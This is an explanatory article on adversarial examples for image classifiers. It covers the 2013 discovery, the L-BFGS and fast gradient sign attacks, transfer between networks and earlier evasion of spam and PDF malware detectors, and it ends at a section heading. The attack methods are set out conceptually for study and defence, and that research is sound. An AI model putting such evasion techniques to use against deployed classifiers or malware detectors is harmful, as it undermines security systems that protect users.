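# Adversarial examples for image classifiers: from the 2013 discovery to printed patches

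## How an image classifier works and how perturbations are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus". An adversarial example is an input chosen to make the classifier return the wrong label. It is usually an ordinary photograph changed so slightly that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference, although some later examples are printed stickers that anyone can see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers then quickly developed new ways of making adversarial examples, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues describe 29 of them in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

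Nearly all of this work concerns neural networks, which learn to classify from labelled pictures and not from rules that a programmer writes.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of pixels, each with one brightness value. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1, which makes the smallest step between levels 1/255, or about 0.004.

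Listing an image's pixel values in a fixed order turns it into a vector, x. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels gives a list of 784 numbers, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, gives 150,528. The picture can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and any change to the picture as a step away from that point in one of a great many directions.

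A neural network is a function that passes this vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, many layers slide small filters across the picture and reuse the same weights at every position, so the network has far fewer weights to learn.

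The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities pᵢ by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If a network with three classes gives logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability, "cat".

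The 0.87 is the network's confidence. The probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so even a picture of television static gets a full set of probabilities. The formula doesn't guarantee that a network with 87% confidence is right 87% of the time.

Each label corresponds to a region of the space of possible pictures. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes score equally. To change a picture's label, an attacker has to move the picture across a boundary, and the question is how short that step can be.

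### The loss and its gradients

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.14 if the picture really shows a cat and about 4.14 if it shows a ship.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. In training, a program computes this gradient for a batch of labelled pictures, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe it, in the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, as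 finding how performance on each image depends on the weight of each connection.

Most attacks use the same algorithm as training, but they hold the weights fixed and change the pixels. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. To make the network miss a cat, the attacker changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss for "cat". To make it answer "ship", the attacker changes them in the direction that lowers the loss for "ship". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently, so anyone who can train the network already has the main tool for attacking it.

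### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation, r, is the difference between the altered picture and the original. Its size is a matter of definition, and the literature uses several. Most belong to one family, the p-norms, which raise the absolute value of each entry to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root:

‖r‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates the others, and the result is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit may alter every value in the picture, but none by more than the limit. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the changes, regardless of their size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, while other researchers count colour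 values separately. The root-mean-square distortion is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, which gives a rough typical change per value.

Two changes to a 224 by 224 colour picture show how much these measures can differ. The first shifts all 150,528 values by a single 8-bit step, 1/255, while the second changes only one pixel, from black to white.

| Measure | Every value shifted by 1/255 | One black pixel turned white |
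|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| ℓ0, in pixels | 50,176 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square | 0.0039 | 0.0045 |

The ℓ2 figure in the first column is √150,528 × 1/255, or about 388/255. The two changes are about the same size in ℓ2, but the second is 255 times as large as the first in ℓ∞, and the first is about 50,000 times as large as the second in ℓ0. A person would probably not notice the first change but might see the second as a white dot.

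The number of values in the picture also matters. An ℓ2 norm of 1.52 spread evenly over a 784-value greyscale picture changes each value by about 0.054, or 14 steps of the 8-bit scale, compared with one step in the larger picture. So ℓ2 figures for pictures of different sizes are not comparable, which is a good reason to report the root-mean-square figure, as Szegedy and colleagues did.

The wording and units can also mislead. Carlini and Wagner describe ℓ2 distance in passing as "root-mean-square", though their formula does not divide by the number of values. A limit on perturbation size is also hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues give 0.007 as the size of one 8-bit step because they measure it after their network converts the picture to its own range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 0.004.

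None of these measures closely matches human perception. A detailed photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, yet its ℓ2 distance from the original can be large. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and leave the search for a better one to others. They use ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ largely because earlier papers had used them, and because a defence they wanted to test was claimed to be secure under two of the three.

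### What the attacker wants and knows

Whether a network resists attack depends on the attacker's goals and resources. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about these a threat model. For adversarial examples, it normally includes a norm for measuring the size of the perturbation and a limit on that size.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the label chosen. Getting the network to label a dog as a similar breed generally takes a smaller perturbation than getting it to label the dog as a fire engine. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a wrong label picked at random, for the easiest one and for the hardest.

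Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's design and all its weights and can therefore compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and Wagner call white-box access a realistic assumption because earlier work had shown that an attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the target. This method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one network to fool another.

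The most common defence term, adversarial training, means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Wiyatno and colleagues warn that the term means something different for generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. Researchers judge a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit on perturbation size.

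### The datasets and the early networks

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled pictures. Each has a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set of pictures left out of training.

MNIST, the smallest of the datasets, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). No writer contributed to both sets. A plain linear classifier, with one layer and no nonlinearity, gets 12.0% of the test digits wrong. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, gets 0.95% wrong, or 0.8% if its training set also includes artificially distorted digits. The lowest error listed on the MNIST page is 0.23%, from a committee of 35 convolutional networks in 2012. Convolutional networks were used commercially well before the deep learning boom. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document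 Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a cheque-reading system, built on convolutional character recognisers, that processed several million cheques a day.

CIFAR-10 is more difficult. Its images are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. An early convolutional baseline had an error of 18%, which fell to 11% when altered copies of the training images were added to the training set.

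ImageNet is much larger, with over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Most papers that mention it mean the subset used in an annual competition, the ImageNet Large-Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. This subset has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, so researchers rescale and crop them, often to 224 by 224 pixels. Because there are 1,000 classes and many are similar, researchers usually report two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's first choice is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among the network's five most probable labels.

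AlexNet made this competition famous. It has eight layers with weights and 60 million parameters, which are the numbers the network learns. Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 test images. A variant won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

A Google team led by Christian Szegedy, who was also first author of the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, introduced GoogLeNet in 2014. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes 22 layers with parameters, most of them grouped into "Inception" modules that apply filters of several sizes in parallel. GoogLeNet has more layers than AlexNet but far fewer parameters, about 7 million according to *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018). It won that year's contest, and *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture*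 (2019) gives its top-5 error as about 6.67%. The next landmark was ResNet, which *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) identifies as the first entry to beat human accuracy, with a top-5 error below 5%.

All of these error rates were measured on natural pictures that nobody had altered to cause mistakes. They don't show how a classifier performs on images that have almost the same pixel values as a test picture but that no camera recorded.

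### What researchers assumed in 2013

Earlier arguments about deep networks had implicitly assumed that, within some small radius of any training picture x, the network will give every altered picture x + r a high probability of the correct class. Szegedy and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Few people had thought it needed checking. Researchers hoped deep networks would recognise the same object from a new viewpoint, even though the new picture can be very far from the original when measured in pixels. Correct classification of nearby pictures seemed to follow from that.

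The assumption was reasonable because a change too small to see does not alter what a photograph shows, so a network that has learned what buses look like should still classify a photograph of a bus correctly after such a change. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar argument based on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not treat two inputs differently if every value differs by less than that.

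An image classifier is a function with millions of learned weights, so common sense about photographs may not apply to it. Nothing in the training procedure forces the function's output to stay nearly constant when a picture changes slightly, and Szegedy and colleagues found that it did not.

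## 2013: the discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues came across adversarial examples while trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, the team searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

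The paper appeared in December 2013 and reports two results. The first is about whether single units inside a network have a meaning of their own, and the second is the discovery of adversarial examples.

### Single units and random directions

A unit is one of the numbers that a layer computes. A layer with n units responds to a picture x with a vector of n numbers, φ(x). To find out what a unit had learned, researchers ran thousands of pictures through the network, picked out the few that gave the unit its highest values, and looked for something they had in common. If the top pictures all showed white flowers, the researchers would call it a white-flower unit.

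This method finds the pictures x that maximise ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, the inner product of the layer's response with a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, so the score mixed all the units in random proportions. They tried this on MNIST with a convolutional network and on ImageNet with AlexNet. The top pictures for a random mixture seemed to belong together as well as those for a single unit did. For one random direction in AlexNet, for example, the top pictures showed white dogs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of responses rather than in its separate units.

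The evidence was rows of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, objected that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In an earlier psychology experiment, people shown random word lists came up with themes such as "related to motel service". He asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large random set of pictures, which is the comparison the paper needed.

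Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with a score. They gathered pictures in which people had already outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked where in the pictures its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared those areas with the outlines of each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either one covers. A unit with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept, and a layer's result is the number of different concepts its units detect.

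They applied this to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, then rotated the layer's responses at random. Each new "unit" is a random mixture of the old ones, much like the random directions of 2013. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so the network classifies exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. If random directions were as meaningful as single units, the count would have stayed about the same.

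This method can only detect concepts that somebody has outlined, so it misses directions that respond to anything else. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues (2017) report that, in their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units, which is consistent with both papers. They also show a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, so a single unit doesn't always have a single meaning. Szegedy and colleagues were right that a random direction can look meaningful, but later evidence contradicts their stronger claim that there is no distinction between single units and random mixtures of them.

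### How the attack works

Experiments of this kind use pictures from ordinary collections. To find adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues had to search the space around each picture.

Suppose a network correctly labels a picture x "school bus" and the attacker wants it to answer "ostrich". Let f(x) be the network's label for x, l the target label and m the number of pixel values. The ideal attack solves this problem:

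minimise ‖r‖₂

subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The last condition, called a box constraint, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid picture. The condition on the label is harder to handle. The function f jumps from one label to another and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient to show the attacker which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with a smooth penalty:

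minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is the one from training, computed as if "ostrich" were the correct answer, so it falls as the network gives "ostrich" a higher probability. The other term is the constant c times the size of the perturbation. Moving the picture further from the original therefore reduces the total only if it lowers the loss by more than c per unit of distance. A very high c leaves the picture unchanged, while a c close to zero gets the picture classified as "ostrich" but changes it more than necessary.

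The attacker therefore tries several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that still produces the target label, which generally comes from the highest c that works. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, which can't be meant literally when c multiplies |r|. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, multiply the loss by the constant instead, so the lowest value that works is the right one. They start with a tiny constant and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly test the midpoint between a value that fails and one that works until the two are close together.

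An algorithm called L-BFGS minimises the objective for each value of the constant. It uses the last few gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing, so it can choose better steps than a method that uses only the current one. The box-constrained version also keeps the pixel values within their limits.

The answer is only approximate. Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). But a network's loss has many low points, and L-BFGS stops at one of them even though a closer adversarial example may lie at another. The loss is also an imperfect substitute for the label. With three or more classes, two pictures on the edge of the "ostrich" region can have different losses, so the nearest picture with a given loss may not be the nearest picture labeled "ostrich".

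Tabacof and Valle add that if the attacker accepts any wrong label, finding the smallest distortion is a non-convex problem even for a linear classifier. The attacker starts inside the region of the correct class and has to compare the distances to several boundaries. Every distortion these attacks produce is therefore an upper limit on the smallest one needed, and a better search might find a smaller one.

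### How small the changes were

On AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white. Szegedy and colleagues show a school bus and several other pictures beside their altered versions. AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The perturbations are so faint that the researchers had to magnify them tenfold for the figure. They chose the examples at random and state that they did not select the best ones afterwards.

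The attack also worked on a network with about a billion parameters that had learned without labels from roughly 10 million YouTube images. The team trained a simple car detector on the network's last layer, then altered pictures of cars so that the detector missed them.

The team also attacked six MNIST classifiers, none of them convolutional, and measured the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images down to 0%. Three were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers, and the last put a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

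| MNIST classifier | Test error before the attack | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

These are root-mean-square figures, equal to about 15 to 36 grey levels per pixel. They are much larger than the figure for AlexNet, partly because an MNIST image has few pixels. As straight-line distances, 0.058 on MNIST is about 1.6, while 0.0065 on a 224 by 224 colour picture is about 2.5. The linear classifier with very strong weight decay needed the largest changes, but it already misclassified a fifth of the unaltered test digits.

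Random noise of similar size did far less damage. When the team added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images, both networks with hidden layers still had 100% accuracy, to the precision of the paper's table. At 0.3, their accuracy was about 95%. Even at 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, accuracy was 51%.

The difference comes from the direction of the change. Noise of 0.1 moves a 784-pixel picture a distance of about 2.8, while the average adversarial change moves it only 1.6. But the noise is spread over 784 dimensions, so its component along any chosen direction is typically only about 0.1. The optimiser moves the picture entirely in a direction that affects the network's output.

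### Do the examples fool other networks?

To test whether adversarial examples were accidents of a single network's weights, Szegedy and colleagues fed each classifier's examples to the other five. Examples from the network with 200 units per layer raised the error of the 100-unit network from 0% to 20.3%. Examples from the 100-unit network raised the 200-unit network's error only to 6.6%. Noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either network.

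The linear classifier with very strong weight decay produced the examples that transferred best, with error rates between 34% and 76% on the other models. Its perturbations were also the largest, at 0.14, but size alone doesn't explain the result, because noise of 0.3 caused error rates of only 3% to 16% on the same models.

Not every figure in the table is evidence of transfer. The linear classifier with very strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples from the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so those examples did not increase its error.

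For a harder test, the team trained networks on different data by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, A and B. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each half, and another network with layers of 123 and 456 units on half A. They then altered the test images to fool each network in turn. The table gives each network's error on the altered images.

| Change to the test images | 100-100 network, half A | 123-456 network, half A | 100-100 network, half B |
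|---|---|---|---|
| Made for 100-100, half A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for 123-456, half A (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for 100-100, half B (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for 100-100, half A, scaled to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for 123-456, half A, scaled to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for 100-100, half B, scaled to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
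| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At minimum distortion, the examples barely transfer between the two halves. The highest error rate is 8.2%. The first network's examples produce a 5.9% error rate on the half B network, compared with 2.4% for noise, and those 3.5 extra mistakes per hundred images are hard to reconcile with the paper's phrase "a relatively large fraction". When the distortion is scaled to 0.1, the same comparison is 43% against 2.7%, which is much stronger evidence of transfer.

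The jump makes sense because a minimum-distortion example lies just across the decision boundary of the network it was made for. Another network's boundary may be slightly further away, and a longer step in the same direction can cross that one too. After scaling, examples made for either of the two networks trained on half A fooled the other at least 96% of the time, even though the networks differed in size. For the two networks of identical size trained on different halves, the rates were 43% and 27%, so sharing training data mattered more in this experiment than sharing a design.

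The printed formula for the scaling is x + 0.1 (x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂, where x′ is the adversarial example. With the usual Euclidean norm, the perturbation has a total length of 0.1, or a root-mean-square size of about 0.0036, which would shrink the change instead of enlarging it. The formula works only if the norm is the root-mean-square size.

All these transfer figures come from small networks on MNIST. The paper has no comparable figures for ImageNet, where researchers first tested transfer on a large scale in 2016.

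### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers had been fooling classifiers for years by 2013. Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on linear spam filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. A spammer can beat it by misspelling the words that count most heavily against a message and adding words that usually appear in legitimate mail. Starting with the words with the largest weights keeps the number of changes small and the message readable.

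Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier. Their strongest evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli point out that this strategy was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for a nonlinear one, so its failure was little evidence that a better attack would also fail.

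Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, reposted in 2017), built that better attack. Their detectors compute a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs. The attacker uses gradient descent to make the score as low as possible while staying within a fixed distance of the original:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

They first demonstrated it on MNIST, with a linear SVM trained on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s. They altered a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels, or about 6 per pixel on average. The altered image looked only slightly like a 7.

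The serious target was again PDF malware detection. The detectors counted keywords in a file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Linear SVMs missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much harder to fool. This was mainly because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues overcame this by adding a term to the attack's objective that draws the file towards known harmless files.

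They also attacked detectors they had no direct access to, using a substitute trained on only 100 files. These attacks worked nearly as often as those made with full knowledge of the target. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer, at least between classifiers that use the same algorithm but different training data. Biggio co-wrote both papers, so he is claiming priority for his own work, but the dates support the claim.

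Gradient attacks on neural networks, and a form of transfer, therefore came before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Their contribution was to show that a change too small to see could fool the best image classifiers of the time, and that adversarial examples could transfer between networks of different designs. Biggio and Roli describe the two papers as a parallel discovery from different starting points, which seems fair.

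Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, treat "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" as synonyms, and see the newer literature as distinguished by its preference for the smallest possible change. Biggio and Roli think this preference misleads people about security. An attacker who can change an input by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will use the full amount to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. The scaled-up examples on MNIST support their point.

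Most later work on images nevertheless started from the 2013 image paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credits it with helping to start research on both adversarial attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also tried using adversarial examples as extra training data, since a network could learn from its mistakes on images very close to the ones it was trained on. They trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units on a mix of the original images and a pool of adversarial examples. During training, they kept replacing part of the pool with new examples generated against the current network.

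The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size gets 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. On 10,000 test images, an error of 1.2% means 40 fewer mistakes than 1.6% but only 10 fewer than 1.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The team saw an improvement only when they made adversarial changes to the outputs of each layer as well as to the input pictures, and trained the layers above on the changed outputs. Changing the outputs of the higher layers seemed to help most.

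The 1.2% error rate is for ordinary digits. The paper reports no figure for how well the retrained network resisted a fresh attack, so the experiment is evidence that adversarial training can improve accuracy, not that it works as a defence. Shalizi raised the concern that the training might just move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

### How far a small change can grow

A perturbation passes through every layer before it reaches the logits, and each layer may enlarge it. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much enlargement is possible in AlexNet. For layer k, they looked for a number Lₖ, called a Lipschitz bound, such that

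‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

for every input x and every change r. In words, the layer never stretches a change by more than a factor of Lₖ. The ReLU function can't increase the distance between two inputs, so the most a layer can stretch a change is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The bounds for AlexNet's five convolutional layers are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its three fully connected layers are 3.12, 4 and 4.

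The bound for a chain of layers is the product of the bounds for each layer. For these eight layers, the product is about 790,000, assuming the pooling and normalisation steps between them don't amplify changes. In theory, a change of length 1 in the picture could therefore move the logits by up to about 790,000.

A large upper bound does not prove that a network has adversarial examples, as the authors point out. Each layer's bound describes the direction it stretches most, and these directions need not line up from one layer to the next. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the opposite. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, but together they return every input unchanged.

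A small bound would guarantee that no small perturbation could change the label, but AlexNet's bound is far too large for that. If the top logit leads the next by 10, the bound rules out a change of label only for perturbations shorter than about 0.000009, which is over 400 times smaller than a one-step change to a single 8-bit colour value. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training. They also acknowledged that the bounds don't explain why the examples transfer.

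Shalizi found the Lipschitz analysis "not very persuasive", noting that a Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space, while adversarial examples concern what happens near particular images.

### The pockets hypothesis

The results raised the question of how a network can classify almost every test image correctly and yet misclassify an image very close to almost every one of those images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but also dense, so one lies near virtually every image.

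They compared the pockets of adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A fraction lies between any two points on the number line, however close, yet a number chosen at random from the line has zero probability of being a fraction. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

The comparison with the rational numbers can't be exact. A network's logits change continuously with the picture, so if "ostrich" has the highest logit at some point by any margin, it also has the highest logit throughout a small ball around that point. Adversarial regions therefore have some volume, unlike the rational numbers, and the important question is how large that volume is.

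Tabacof and Valle used random noise to test whether the pockets were isolated points, in which case a little noise would be enough to move an image out of them. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear model and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. To each image they added noise with a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the adversarial perturbation, drew 100 samples at each level, and recorded the labels.

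The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation, especially for OverFeat, to move the images completely out of the adversarial regions. The original images were even more stable under noise. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images lie in relatively dense regions. This would also help to explain transfer, since two slightly different decision boundaries could both leave such a region on the wrong side.

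Their test has the same limitation as any test with random noise. A classifier still labels a photograph correctly after a great deal of noise is added, even though a decision boundary lies very close to the photograph in one particular direction. An adversarial region could likewise be thin in one direction and broad in thousands of others, and random noise would rarely reveal how thin it is. The experiment therefore rules out isolated points, but the adversarial regions could still be thin layers.

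*Multi-attacks* (2023) suggests that a great many separate regions surround each picture. It reports single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 different ImageNet pictures, make the classifier give each picture its own chosen wrong label. With 1,000 classes, 100 pictures can be labelled in 1,000¹⁰⁰ ways, and a simple model estimates the number of regions around each picture from the number of these combinations an attacker can reach. The estimate has hundreds of digits, but the author calls the model a toy theory.

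Participants in Shalizi's reading group suggested simpler explanations in 2014. One pointed out that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most pictures might be near some decision boundary whatever the classifier. Shalizi pointed to the large gaps between training pictures, where training does nothing to keep the network smooth. The following month, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples didn't require strange pockets, because nearly linear networks would be vulnerable without them.

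## 2014: the fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because the networks are too close to linear. Early explanations had instead blamed extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument starts with a classifier that has no hidden layers.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·x. A perturbation r changes the score to w·x + w·r. Suppose the attacker can change each value by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε:

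r = ε sign(w)

Every change now pushes the score in the same direction. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the total shift is

w·r = ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε·m·n

The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation is ε however many values the picture has, but its effect on the score grows with n.

A 224 by 224 colour picture has n = 150,528 input values. If every weight has size m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the attack shifts the score by about 10.5. If that score is a logit and the others stay the same, the odds of the class rise by a factor of about 36,000. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the shift would typically be ε·m·√n, or about 0.03.

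A linear model responds to whatever part of the input matches its weights, even if other patterns in the picture are far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture.

### The method

Deep networks are nonlinear overall but built largely from linear or nearly linear parts. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units stay switched on. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers chose such units because they make networks easier to train. Even sigmoid units, an older type whose output flattens at both ends, work best when their inputs fall mostly in the middle range, where the output is nearly linear.

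If the loss J is close to linear around a picture, then

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + r·∇ₓJ

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the best perturbation within the limit is

r = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient per picture, while the L-BFGS attack of 2013 had to solve a whole series of optimisation problems. On an exactly linear loss, a second gradient would be the same as the first, so more steps would gain nothing. The more the gradient changes along the way, the worse a single step does.

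Unlike L-BFGS, FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and accepts any wrong label, so it can fail on a particular picture.

The paper's best-known figure shows FGSM applied to GoogLeNet. It contains a photograph of a panda, a perturbation that looks like coloured static, and the sum of the two. The sum looks like the photograph, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon". Here ε is 0.007, so each colour value moves up or down by a single 8-bit step.

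Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured how often FGSM works on ImageNet. With ε between 2 and 32 levels of the 8-bit scale, the network in their main experiments had a top-1 error of about 63% to 69%, compared with about 22% on unaltered pictures. Raising ε from 2 to 32 did hardly any more damage, which is not how a linear function behaves. An attack that took many small steps and recomputed the gradient each time caused errors on more than 99% of pictures.

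### Error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Goodfellow and colleagues made most of their measurements on small images. Several of the experiments used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest value from a set of linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
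| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Goodfellow et al. also trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for this model, so no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε could increase the loss more.

An ε of 0.25 is easy to see. It moves each pixel by about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white and gives the altered digits a mottled grey background. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" defends this choice on the grounds that an MNIST pixel basically records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate changes of this size, and that people can still read the digits. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than the one about the panda. L-BFGS had fooled small MNIST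 networks with changes about a quarter as large. The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to interpret because ε = 0.1 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

### Evidence against pockets

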